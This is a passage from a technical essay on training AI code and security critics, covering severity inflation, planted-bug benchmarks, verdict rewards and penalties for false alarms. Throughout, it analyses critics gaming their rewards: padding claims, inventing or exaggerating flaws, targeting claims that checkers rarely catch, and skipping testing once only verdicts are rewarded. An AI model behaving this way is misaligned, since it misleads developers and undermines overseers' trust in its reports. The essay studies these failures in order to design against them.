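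Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem in the code, but the scanner and curl's developers agreed on the severity of only four of those. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Some of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its bar for a Low vulnerability. The scanner also overrated these flaws by only one step, and it readily used the bottom of the scale, unlike the older models in *Narratives Mislead*. It had earlier found one of the worst curl flaws in years, which the developers graded High.

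Stenberg's explanation is that AI tools find strange combinations of options that do misbehave but that hardly anyone would use. This fits the missing-context account, because a model can establish the misbehavior from the code, but the code doesn't show how people use the program. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at judging severity and almost never understate it.

### Telling the causes apart

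These cases have several possible causes. An inflated rating looks much the same whichever cause produced it, but the causes differ in what should make the inflation grow or shrink.

| Possible cause | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Reports written for bounties | Ratings fall when the model sees the same facts without the reporter's claims about impact |
| Prompts that demand a flaw | The model reports fewer flaws in sound code when the prompt accepts "none found" |
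| Missing context | Errors shrink when the model learns how people use the software, and people without those facts misjudge the same flaws |
| General preference training | A model rates flaws higher after ordinary chat training than before it, even when it isn't acting as a critic |
| Approval training of the critic | Ratings rise as training on critiques goes on, most of all for claims that raters can't check |

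The e-mail example supports the first cause, since the score dropped when the reporter's claims moved to a field that didn't count. But the new format also listed the facts that the report left open, so the example doesn't separate this cause from missing context. Bounties might also affect models indirectly. If a model learned what bug reports look like from ones written to earn money, it could exaggerate even when it reads only code, and removing the reporter's claims wouldn't reveal that.

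A model's prompt can explain why it invents a flaw better than why it overrates a flaw's severity. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models reported vulnerabilities in safe code, apparently because the prompt led them to expect one. But the models in *Narratives Mislead* received a description of a flaw and only had to score its severity, and they still scored it too high. Mythos Preview's prompt amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability, but it could answer that there was none.

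Missing context is the explanation with the broadest support. It fits the downgrades at Temporal, MinIO and curl, and it affects people too. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) notes that human assessments of severity depend heavily on the information available to the analyst and their familiarity with the project. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) cites a study in which severity judgments shifted with the product and the other reports in the batch. But missing context alone can't explain why models overrate severity more often than they underrate it, because an assessor who guessed neutrally about unknown facts would make both kinds of error.

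General preference training could push severity ratings upward, since reward models tend to favor confident answers and raters may prefer an adviser who errs on the side of caution. The evidence is thin, because most of the models in these studies had gone through such training and none of the studies compared ratings before and after it. Gemini's tendency to understate urgency suggests that ordinary chat training doesn't always raise ratings, and the close agreement that Carlini and colleagues found suggests that any increase can be small.

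Training a critic on approval could also make it overrate severity, so a test of that cause has to hold the others fixed. Researchers could give successive versions of one critic the same flaws, prompt and facts about how people use the software. A bounty hunter's claims or a missing fact would then affect every version alike, and only the training on critiques would differ. Researchers could also train a second critic on approval from raters who prefer mild criticism. If approval drives the severity ratings, that critic should come to understate severity, which none of the other causes would explain.

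## Scoring critics against bugs planted in advance

Researchers who want to compare how severely different critics rate the same flaws need flaws they know are real, and one way to get them is to plant them. McAleese and colleagues planted flaws in most of CriticGPT's training data, a procedure they call tampering.

### How contractors planted bugs

A contractor added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's answer to a programming task, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They ran a critic on the altered answer three times to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. Finally, the same contractor rated and ranked four critiques of the altered answer, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description.

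The three-sample check is lenient. A critic that finds a bug 80% of the time still has about a 49% chance ($1 - 0.8^3$) of missing it at least once in three tries. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. They replaced the critic twice while collecting data, so contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

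If the edits that planted the bugs had left a telltale mark, a critic could have learned to spot the mark instead of the bug. To test for this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious mark.

Once the bug is known, raters can answer the first question on the rating form, whether a critique names it. McAleese and colleagues call this measure critique-bug inclusion, and it was their main measure of progress for most of the project. If an answer contains several planted bugs, raters check for each one separately. The training worked well by this measure, as the researchers estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did without its search step.

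### What a known bug changed

Raters agreed more about whether a critique named the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or covered all the serious problems, probably because comparing a critique with a written description of the bug takes less judgment.

McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two contractors agreed on the harder question of which of two critiques was better overall. The contractors often disagreed about critiques of poorly rated answers from ChatGPT's ordinary training data. They agreed significantly more when the answer contained a planted bug and they had its description.

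Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse in GPT-4's evaluations, and they fell behind on natural bugs as well as planted ones. The result on natural bugs is more informative, since critics trained on planted bugs could be expected to be better at finding them. The lower agreement between raters may explain why critics trained only on unaltered answers did worse on natural bugs, but those critics also saw fewer serious bugs in training, because many unaltered answers have no serious flaw. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some contractors the altered code without the description.

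Even with planted bugs, CriticGPT's reward was still based on human approval rather than an automatic score, although the contractors knew about at least one real flaw. The reward model predicted their overall rankings, and a contractor could rank a critique that missed the planted bug above one that named it, perhaps for being shorter or sounding more expert. If the contractors also liked alarming language, training would still have favored it.

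### What the measure leaves open

Critique-bug inclusion measures only recall. If each claim in a critique independently has probability $p$ of naming the planted bug, a critique with $n$ claims names it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 10\%$, a critique with one claim scores 10%, one with three scores 27% and one with ten scores 65%. Even the tenth claim adds about 4 percentage points, so a critic trained on this measure alone would always gain by guessing again. In practice, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more spurious complaints.

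Someone has to check a critic's other claims separately instead of counting them all as false. ChatGPT wrote the code and may have made mistakes of its own before the contractor added one. A critic that finds such a mistake deserves credit, even though the contractor's description doesn't mention it.

The measure also ignores severity. A critique that correctly describes a minor planted bug but calls it catastrophic gets the same score as one that rates its severity accurately.

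The planted bugs may even have encouraged exaggeration, though nobody has tested whether this happened to CriticGPT. The researchers found that planted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs a rater had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. A critic trained mostly on severe bugs could come to expect them. Suppose that 60% of planted bugs are severe but only 20% of natural ones are, and that the critic sees a clue that is twice as likely to appear with a severe bug as with a mild one. The clue raises the odds of a severe bug from 1.5 to 3 (a 75% probability) among planted bugs, and from 0.25 to 0.5 (33%) among natural ones. A critic that learned the planted mix would greatly overestimate the chance that a bug in ordinary code is severe, even if it read every clue correctly.

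### Clean answers as controls

The most direct fix is to show the critic the same answer with and without the planted flaw. A critic that objects to everything will catch the flaw, but it will also object to the version without it.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) used such pairs to test language models that recommend products, books, films, news and local businesses. The flaw is in the user's request rather than in an AI's answer. In one pair, the user wants brunch on Sunday at 10 a.m., and the data list a restaurant as open from 7:00 to 14:30 that day. In the clean request, the user asks the model to confirm that the restaurant will be open. In the flawed one, the user says it is closed on Sundays and asks for other suggestions. A good response points out the mistake.

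The researchers gave 400 such pairs to 11 models, which produced 4,400 responses to clean requests and 4,400 to flawed ones.

| Result | Number out of 4,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to a clean request | 24 | 0.55% |
| Detected the planted flaw | 2,176 | 49.45% |
| Got both versions right | 2,158 | 49.05% |

The last row is the most useful, because a model can't do well on it by objecting to requests indiscriminately. A model that objected at random to a share $p$ of all requests would get both versions right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. In 18 cases, the model caught the planted flaw but also objected to the clean request. Those detections deserve less credit, because the model may have objected regardless of the flaw.

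These models made very few false objections and missed about half of the real flaws. But they were general-purpose models asked for a recommendation, and nobody had trained them to find fault. A critic rewarded for its critiques might behave quite differently, so the result mainly shows how to use a control. The rate of false objections is also approximate, because AI judges decided whether each response had objected, and in a separate check they disagreed with people on roughly 5% of responses.

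Clean controls are harder to find in code, because a program with no planted bug may still contain bugs of its own. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Sabry, 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's study of how often models reject correct programs and audited its benchmarks. For one benchmark, a set of basic programming problems, the released checking code never ran the test assertions, so a broken program could count as correct.

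Under the original scoring, Sabry's AI reviewers rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs when asked to explain and fix any faults. With adjudicated labels, the rate fell to 5.9%, or 3.7% when the models gave just a verdict, so many of the apparent false alarms were probably valid criticisms of mislabeled programs. The rates of 26% and 36% that Jin and Chen reported for GPT-4o may be too high for the same reason. A developer who used such labels as controls would penalize the critic for finding real faults.

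Even a perfect control can't catch every critic that invents flaws. A critic could learn to report nothing in the clean version but add several invented flaws whenever it finds the real bug in the altered one.

### Bugs of known severity

Detecting severity inflation would require the person who plants a bug to also grade its severity. If $s^*$ is that person's grade and $s$ is the critic's, the average of $s - s^*$ shows whether the critic tends to grade too high or too low. A critic whose errors are equally large in both directions averages zero.

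On the four-grade scale that Saunders and colleagues used, a critic can't overrate a Critical bug or underrate a Minor one, so Medium and Major bugs are the most informative. CriticGPT's planted bugs tended to be severe, which left less room to observe overrating.

Severity also depends on how people use the software, so the task has to describe that use. The hole in the `/safedir` path check is serious on a public server and much less so in a script that only its author runs. A test could use the same code twice and change only the sentence about who can reach it. A well-calibrated critic should rate the hole as less severe in the private script, while one that has learned to overstate flaws may call it critical both times. Because experts can disagree widely about severity, several people should grade each bug, and the test should leave out bugs whose grades differ too much.

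### More realistic bugs

Planted bugs can also differ from natural ones in ways that are harder to see than severity. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that holds the programming tasks fixed and changes only where the bug comes from. People planted some bugs by making one to four small edits to a correct solution. Others were mistakes that models made while attempting the task. In a third group, people edited a model's faulty attempt and left it faulty. The table shows how often two strong models repaired each kind without seeing test results.

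| Source of the bug | Share of tests the buggy program failed | Repaired by GPT-5.2 | Repaired by Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people in a correct solution | 66.2% | 67.7% | 76.4% |
| Model's mistake, edited by people | 54.2% | 36.2% | 39.4% |
| Mistake by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.5% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistake by gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 17.3% | 13.4% |

The models repaired planted bugs three to six times as often as natural model errors. One likely reason is that the rest of a program with a planted bug is still correct and shows what the author intended, whereas a model that misunderstood the task may have gotten the whole design wrong. These figures measure repair, and a critic can sometimes identify a bug it can't fix. Still, they suggest that a high score on planted bugs may be weak evidence of a critic's ability to find the mistakes models actually make. McAleese and colleagues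 reduced this problem by planting bugs in model-written code, so their data is most like the second row.

They also suggest training models to plant the bugs, so that the results look more like a model's own errors, but this has proved difficult. According to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), simply prompting a model to insert bugs leads to superficial one-line changes. Choi and colleagues trained one model both to write bugs and to fix them, and rewarded it for writing bugs that it could fix only some of the time. The bugs became harder, as intended, but also less realistic. The model's ability to repair human-written bugs improved early in training and then declined.

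A bug writer rewarded for fooling a critic would probably drift in the same way, toward code that confuses the critic but no programmer would write. Contractors who designed bugs to get past CriticGPT faced a mild form of this pressure.

Real examples of bugs can improve training. Choi and colleagues gave the bug writer extra reward for edits that resembled a reference set of 900 bugs from all their sources, and mixed those bugs into the repair training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and as few as 50 reference bugs brought some benefit. Another approach is to imitate human mistakes directly. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model trained on 10,310 pairs of correct and buggy programs written by people. The model then produced 12,629 new buggy programs.

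Researchers can also have experts annotate existing errors instead of planting new ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and identified the errors in the others. Some of the flaws are natural, including all the medical ones, which models made while answering hard exam questions. Experts wrote the other flaws or models produced them on request, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that these are somewhat artificial.

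In the parts that cover surgery, law and Lojban, experts judged every sentence. This makes the count of false alarms fairer than with a planted bug, because an objection to a sentence that experts found correct is probably wrong. The surgery test included 1,245 correct sentences and 568 flawed ones. But annotation this detailed is expensive, and the tests built on it check only whether a model finds each flaw and describes it correctly, not how serious the model thinks it is.

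### Rewarding the right verdict

Developers can avoid human approval altogether by rewarding a critic for judging correctly whether the whole answer is right. For code, tests can supply the label. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, had a model read a problem and a proposed solution, write a critique and end with a verdict $c$ of true or false. If $c^*$ is the correct verdict, the reward is

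$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, used almost the same rule for a harder task, in which the critic reads the full record of a coding agent's work and decides whether the agent solved the problem:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the critic says yes and the code passes the tests} \\ +1 & \text{if the critic says no and the code fails the tests} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

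The second reward is twice the first, minus one, so the two favor the same behavior. Neither depends on whether anyone likes the critique, and a false objection to a correct answer always lowers the reward.

How strongly this discourages false objections depends on the share $w$ of answers that are wrong. Under the first rule, a critic that always objects earns $w$ on average. If half the answers are wrong, always objecting and always approving both earn 0.5, so the critic can do better only by telling right answers from wrong ones.

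The model that wrote the solutions for Ruan and colleagues solved only about 32% of the problems on its first try, and they describe no step that balances right and wrong solutions. If two thirds of the solutions are wrong, a critic that always objects earns about 0.67. Even a careful critic should object whenever a solution is more likely wrong than right. Because most solutions are wrong, that can be the case even when the code gives mild evidence of being right.

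Ruan and colleagues also labeled solutions leniently. Because slow tests sometimes timed out, they counted a solution as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A critic would therefore get no reward for judging a solution wrong because of a real bug that affected one test in ten. But they mainly wanted a model that writes better code, and they got one. On a benchmark of recent programming problems, their smaller model scored 59.0, compared with 56.6 when they trained it only to write code. It didn't become a reliable judge of its own solutions, since using its critiques to choose among ten of them brought no improvement.

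Hu and Chong did balance their data for reinforcement learning, and their results show the effect on false objections. They started with a general model, trained it on explanations written by a stronger model, and then applied the verdict reward. The table's last column is calculated from their counts.

| Stage | Accuracy | Failed runs the critic recognized | Successful runs the critic rejected |
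|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 57% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| After training on explanations | 66% | 62% | 33% |
| After the verdict reward | 78% | 64% | 15% |

The general model almost never objected. Training on explanations taught it to object, but it then rejected a third of the good work. The verdict reward cut those false objections by more than half, and the critic caught slightly more failures. This is good evidence that the reward can reduce false criticism at the level of the whole answer. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a critic that approved every test run would have been right 66% of the time.

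A critic trained on a balanced set can still raise too many objections in use. Suppose only 10 of every 100 answers are wrong and this critic keeps the same error rates. It would catch about 6 of the wrong answers and reject about 13 of the 90 right ones, so roughly two thirds of its objections would be false.

### Right verdicts for invented reasons

When the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic earns it in full for rejecting a wrong answer, whether it names the real bug or invents one. Hu and Chong have not yet examined whether their critic's analyses are sound.

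Judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it can be separate skills. When Recchia and colleagues tested models on hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed solutions but worse at identifying the error. Critics can also identify bugs in code that a classifier misjudges. In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest classifier was most confidently wrong about whether code had been altered, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time.

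Training a critic on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two responses and list their reasons, then measured what share of human experts' reasons also appeared in the model's list. Training on verdicts alone lowered that share from about 25% to 21%, and on creative writing from 24% to 17%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the share rose from about 25% to 37%. Both kinds of training earned nearly the same reward for verdicts, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the difference.

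The reasons also became vaguer. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and more claims were impossible to verify. The models also made more comments that sounded professional but didn't locate the problem, such as "the code has a logical error". Wang and colleagues explain that careful checking takes effort and adds little reward if an easier cue leads to the same verdict. Their models compared responses and didn't search for bugs, but a code critic rewarded for its verdicts would have the same incentive to skip careful checking. That reward also wouldn't stop it from presenting a guess as a certain and serious flaw.

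Human raters offer little protection against this. One of the programming tests by Recchia and colleagues consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The best model correctly explained the fault in 40% of these arguments, and the human experts in only 26%. This may be partly because experts describe the same fault in different ways. But both did much better on the broader set, which included arguments for the wrong verdict. A rater who has already seen a program fail its tests has little reason to doubt a critique that calls it broken, even if the critique describes a bug that doesn't exist.

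## Penalizing confirmed false alarms

A critic that reaches the right verdict for an invented reason loses no reward unless someone checks the reason. One remedy is to check individual claims and lower the critic's reward when a reported flaw is not real. The quality of the checks matters as much as the size of the penalty.

### When reporting a flaw pays

Suppose a critic suspects a flaw that is real with probability $p$. Reporting it earns $b$ if it is real. If it isn't, a check exposes the false alarm with probability $d$ and the critic loses $c$. Otherwise the rater believes the claim and the critic earns approval $u$. Silence earns zero, so reporting pays when

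$$p\,b + (1-p)\,[(1-d)\,u - d\,c] > 0$$

With $b = 1$, $u = 0.5$, $d = 0.25$ and $c = 1$, a false report receives an average reward of 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.125. The critic therefore gains on average from every report, even when it has made up the flaw.

The penalty has to exceed 1.5 before false reports lose anything on average. For the critic to report only flaws that are more likely real than not, a false report must lose as much on average as a real one gains, which takes a penalty of 5.5. If checks expose every false alarm, a penalty of 1 is enough. In general, the penalty that sets the threshold at $t$ is

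$$c = \frac{1}{d}\left[\frac{t}{1-t}\,b + (1-d)\,u\right]$$

With $b$ and $u$ as above, this gives the following penalties.

| Share of false alarms exposed | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 | 34.5 | 94.5 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The bottom row matches a rule that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes for testing language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than $t$ confident. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper also shows that guessing always beats "I don't know" under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, which most of the popular benchmarks it examines use.

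Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the threshold in the prompt. The model can then adjust to it, and testers can see whether its error rate changes as it should. A software team could ask a critic for only the flaws it is 90% sure of. But the rule assumes that the grader knows the right answer and that all errors are equally bad, and neither assumption usually holds for critiques.

A large penalty can make up for checks that expose few false alarms, but only if those checks rarely reject real flaws. If an expert carefully checks a random quarter of all reports, a penalty of 5.5 works about as well as checking everything with a penalty of 1. If every report instead gets a weak check that exposes a quarter of the false alarms but also rejects 10% of the real flaws, reporting a real flaw earns only 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.35 on average. The critic then gains from reporting a flaw only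 when it is more than 74% sure the flaw is real, up from 50%. If the check rejects 20% of real flaws, the critic does best by never reporting anything.

The critic may also learn which false claims are unlikely to be caught. Suppose checks expose 85% of false alarms about things a test can settle, but only 5% of those about things that are hard to test. If a quarter of the critic's possible false alarms are of the first kind, the average is still 25%. With a penalty of 5.5, the critic maximizes its expected reward by reporting a testable bug only if it is at least 82% sure, and reporting a hard-to-test bug however unsure it is.

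### What counts as confirmation

Running code can prove that a reported bug is real, because one input that makes the program fail is enough, but it is much worse at ruling a bug out, because the input that triggers it may not have been tried.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built a critic called ARBITER around this asymmetry. It reads a competition problem and a program, runs its own tests, and submits a verdict, a diagnosis and a script that generates an input meant to break the program. Three quarters of the reward for rejecting a faulty program depends on that input breaking it. Training raised the share of faulty programs that ARBITER could break from 41% to 63%. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the model almost stopped testing, with tool calls falling from 4.9 per attempt to fewer than one. Its accuracy on new programs stayed below 60% while its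 reward rose.

This shifts the burden of proof to the critic, because developers withhold most of the reward until it shows that a flaw is real. In the formula, that means making $u$ small. If $u$ is zero, any penalty gives an invented flaw a negative expected reward. But many real flaws, such as an error message that reveals too much, have no failing input to prove them. The reward also doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis, so the critic could describe the bug wrongly and still be rewarded for the input.

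Tests can also pass a faulty program. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that test suites used as rewards accept the same wrong programs every time. In an audit of passes that looked mistaken, about 48% were for code that was in fact wrong. A critic would lose reward each time it correctly objected to such a program, and would learn not to report that kind of bug.

Expert reviewers can assess claims that no test covers, but they also reject some true ones. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned it was right only after an hour of investigating, so a reviewer with five minutes would have recorded it as a false alarm.

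A second model is cheap enough to run on every claim, but it may have the same blind spots as other models. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In one case, a person pointed out that a file referred to a directory that didn't exist. The AI reviewer praised the file's folder structure and mentioned the same directory. A model that misread the file in the same way would probably have dismissed the person's complaint as false.

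The easiest signal to collect is whether the developer acts on a comment, but it is a poor test of whether the comment is correct. When OpenAI's reviewer comments, developers change the code in 52.7% of cases, according to Trębacz and colleagues, while more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. The two figures don't cover the same comments, but they suggest that developers don't act on many comments even though they don't think them wrong. A developer may put off a fix, consider it too small to bother with, or never read the comment.

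Suppose 10 of every 100 comments are false, and all 10 are among the 47 that lead to no change. Treating inaction as proof of a false alarm would penalize 37 real findings along with the 10 false ones. The critic would learn to prioritize flaws that are quick to fix, which could mean more nitpicks. Acceptance is also weak evidence that a flaw is real, since an author may make a harmless change just to be done with a comment.

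### A second model that checks the first

The clearest example of a reward that discourages invented flaws comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to read a proof, list its problems and score it. A rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs, and at first the critic's reward depended mainly on how close its score $s'$ came to theirs, $s$:

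$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Shao and colleagues recognized that, on a flawed proof, the critic could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the problems. They therefore had mathematicians grade the critic's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same grading. It gives 0 if every reported problem is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if all of them hold up, unless the analysis misstates something or its score doesn't fit the problems it lists. The full reward became

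$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Suppose the critic gives a flawed proof the right score. It used to earn 1 whatever its reasons. Now it earns 1 if all the problems are real, 0.5 if some are invented, and nothing if they all are.

On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and did the final grading, so some of the gain could come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues do report that when they later used the two kinds of check to score new proofs automatically, the results agreed well with experts' judgments.

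The meta-verifier only has to check problems the critic has already reported, so it can examine every analysis. This makes $d$ close to 1 for any false claim the meta-verifier can recognize.

Multiplying the rewards also discourages padding. Once the critic has named a real problem that justifies its score, adding a doubtful one can't raise its reward but could halve it. That suits grading proofs, but a programmer who wants to hear about every bug might be less happy with a critic that stops after one.

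### Rewards for calibration and coverage

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) targets overstated confidence. Its critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and gives a probability that the program will pass its tests. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave to the outcome. If a program passes, the loss is 0.9 for a critic that gave it a 40% chance and 4.6 for one that gave it a 1% chance. The critic minimizes its average loss by stating its real confidence.

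After training, the stated probabilities differed from the actual pass rates by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for an untrained critic given only instructions. The untrained critic's typical mistake was to be too lenient and expect plausible but wrong programs to pass.

Cao and He trained a programming model at the same time, and limited how far a bad critic could mislead it. The model's training signal for each program was

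$$\tilde A = A + \alpha\,\rho\,S$$

Here $A$ measures how the program did on its tests relative to other attempts at the same task, $S$ measures how the critic scored it relative to the same attempts, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores. If the two are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and the critic has no influence. Fixing $\rho$ at 1 reduced the share of problems solved from 48.3% to 46.0%.

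However, this method doesn't check individual claims. The diagnosis only has to match one of seven broad categories, such as a timeout or a type error, so the method doesn't penalize an invented bug in the right category.

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic according to how much of a checklist its review covers. To build the checklist, the researchers had a model write its own version of a code change, compared it with the version developers had adopted, and turned the differences into checklist items. Because long reviews cover more items by chance, they multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks when a review is much longer than the reference.

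Without this factor, coverage was almost the same (25.4 versus 25.7), but the reviews became too wordy, and their word-overlap score against reference reviews fell from 11.5 to 3.3. The length penalty applies equally to true and false claims, so it discourages padding without teaching the critic which claims are false.

The *Sphinx* benchmark also includes code changes with no bug, where the correct review is "No comment", but these count for only 10% of the score. A critic that found fault with every clean change would lose those 10 points, but could offset the loss by covering about 11 percentage points more of the checklist on the other changes.

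### Precision in a deployed reviewer

The formula that Trębacz and colleagues give for the value of a finding also implies a threshold. If $S$ is the cost that a correct finding saves, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, a finding is worth showing when its probability of being correct exceeds

$$\frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

In the earlier example, a correct finding saved 30 minutes, a check took 10 and a false alarm wasted another 20, so the threshold is 60%. If a correct finding saved 300 minutes instead, the threshold would drop to about 9%.

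OpenAI's results reflect its preference for fewer false alarms over catching every bug. In human evaluations of comments on recent changes to open-source projects, its specially trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5, which saw only the changed lines. Not all of this improvement required missing more bugs, since giving a model the whole codebase and letting it run code improved both precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe the training reward, so their results support aiming for precision but not any particular penalty.

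For automated checks that score a model's code during training, they instead prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms, partly because such checks can use extra information about the task. But they warn that a model trained hard against such a check may become overly cautious. A single penalty is therefore unlikely to suit both uses.

### Will the critic keep quiet about grave flaws?

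The main objection to penalizing false alarms is that a critic may stop reporting serious problems when it is unsure about them. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that a change will delete customer data. With the threshold at 50%, reporting the problem earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the critic leaves it out. But if the bug would take up 300 minutes of the reader's time, the warning saves the reader 0.2 × 300 − 10 − 0.8 × 20 = 34 minutes on average.

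The objection is right about a flat penalty, and related experiments show similar tradeoffs. Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for approving faulty programs, the opposite error. On harder problems, the share of ARBITER's approvals that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs it approved fell from 77% to 63%. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that rewarding code-repair models for changing only the faulty lines made their edits more precise, but that the models fixed fewer programs than with a more balanced reward.

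OpenAI's Codex may also show this problem. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, it reviewed instruction files and caught the smallest share of the flaws that people had found, and 32% of its reviews were brief dismissals that didn't engage with the file's content. This could be a side effect of training for precision, but the study didn't test that, and results for instruction files may not apply to ordinary code.

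One response is to scale the reward with the flaw's severity. Suppose a false report still loses 1 point on average, but a real flaw earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it is Minor, Medium, Major or Critical. Reporting a flaw then raises the expected reward when the chance that it is real exceeds 50%, 33%, 20% or 11%, respectively, so the critic would report the 20% chance of a Critical bug. *VulStamp* (2025), which trains a model to grade security flaws, also weights its training by severity, because rating a high risk as low can do more harm than rating a low risk as high.

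Someone other than the critic must assign the severity that sets the reward. Otherwise, the critic could multiply its reward by eight by calling a Minor flaw Critical. Even with honest grades, about eight in nine of the least certain reports will be false at a threshold of 11%, and all of them will sound serious to the reader.

That is a reason to list tentative concerns separately in the critique, with a smaller penalty and a statement of what would settle each one. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for severity grades. When a report leaves a fact open, the tool would list the possible grades, and a person would review the serious cases that depend on that fact. In their trial on four reports, they let models mark any of the 32 answers as undetermined. The weaker model did so 10 times with the original reports and 26 times with the restructured ones. Flagging uncertainty is honest,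 but a reader can't do much with a list on which nearly everything is uncertain. Limiting the number of tentative concerns would force the critic to choose among them.

Developers can also penalize a critic for staying silent about a flaw they know exists, such as a planted bug. This would help most if some of the planted bugs were grave and hard to confirm. The reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* already penalizes silence about known flaws. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat a finding of no errors as reasonable even when a proof has obvious ones, so its grade alone would favor silence. But a critic that reports no problems has to score the proof 1 to stay consistent, and if the proof is fatally flawed, $R_{\text{score}}$ is zero, which makes the whole reward zero.

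I'd expect no single reply to be enough by itself, and the case for each rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

### Penalizing the wrong severity

As in the earlier worked example, raising the penalty for false alarms doesn't stop a critic from inflating the label on a real flaw, because the penalty applies only to invented flaws. A strict penalty could even make inflation more common, because once the critic can't gain by inventing flaws, exaggerating real ones is the easiest way left to win approval. In the critique of the file-access function, the penalty would discourage the false comment about the missing file mode, but not the overstated one about the printed error.

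Finding an error and judging its severity are partly separate skills. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models that evaluate translations, reports that both the models and trained experts often detected major errors but rated their severity too low. A penalty should therefore apply to severity ratings that are too low as well as those that are too high.

The direct approach is to have someone grade the flaw independently and subtract $k\,|s - s^*|$ from the reward, where $s$ is the critic's grade and $s^*$ the independent one. Suppose each step of inflation wins extra approval of $a$, and someone grades a share $v$ of the flaws. Inflation stops paying when

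$$v\,k > a$$

If each step of exaggeration adds 0.1 to the critic's reward and someone grades a quarter of the flaws, $k$ has to exceed 0.4 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Squaring the gap would work less well on a fine scale, because small exaggerations would still increase the critic's expected reward, as they did in the earlier calculation.

The unsquared penalty has a drawback when the critic is unsure. If a flaw has a 60% chance of being Minor and a 40% chance of being Critical, the critic minimizes its expected penalty by calling it Minor. With a squared penalty, it would choose Medium. Readers can't learn from either grade that the flaw has a 40% chance of being Critical, so the critic also needs a way to state that probability.

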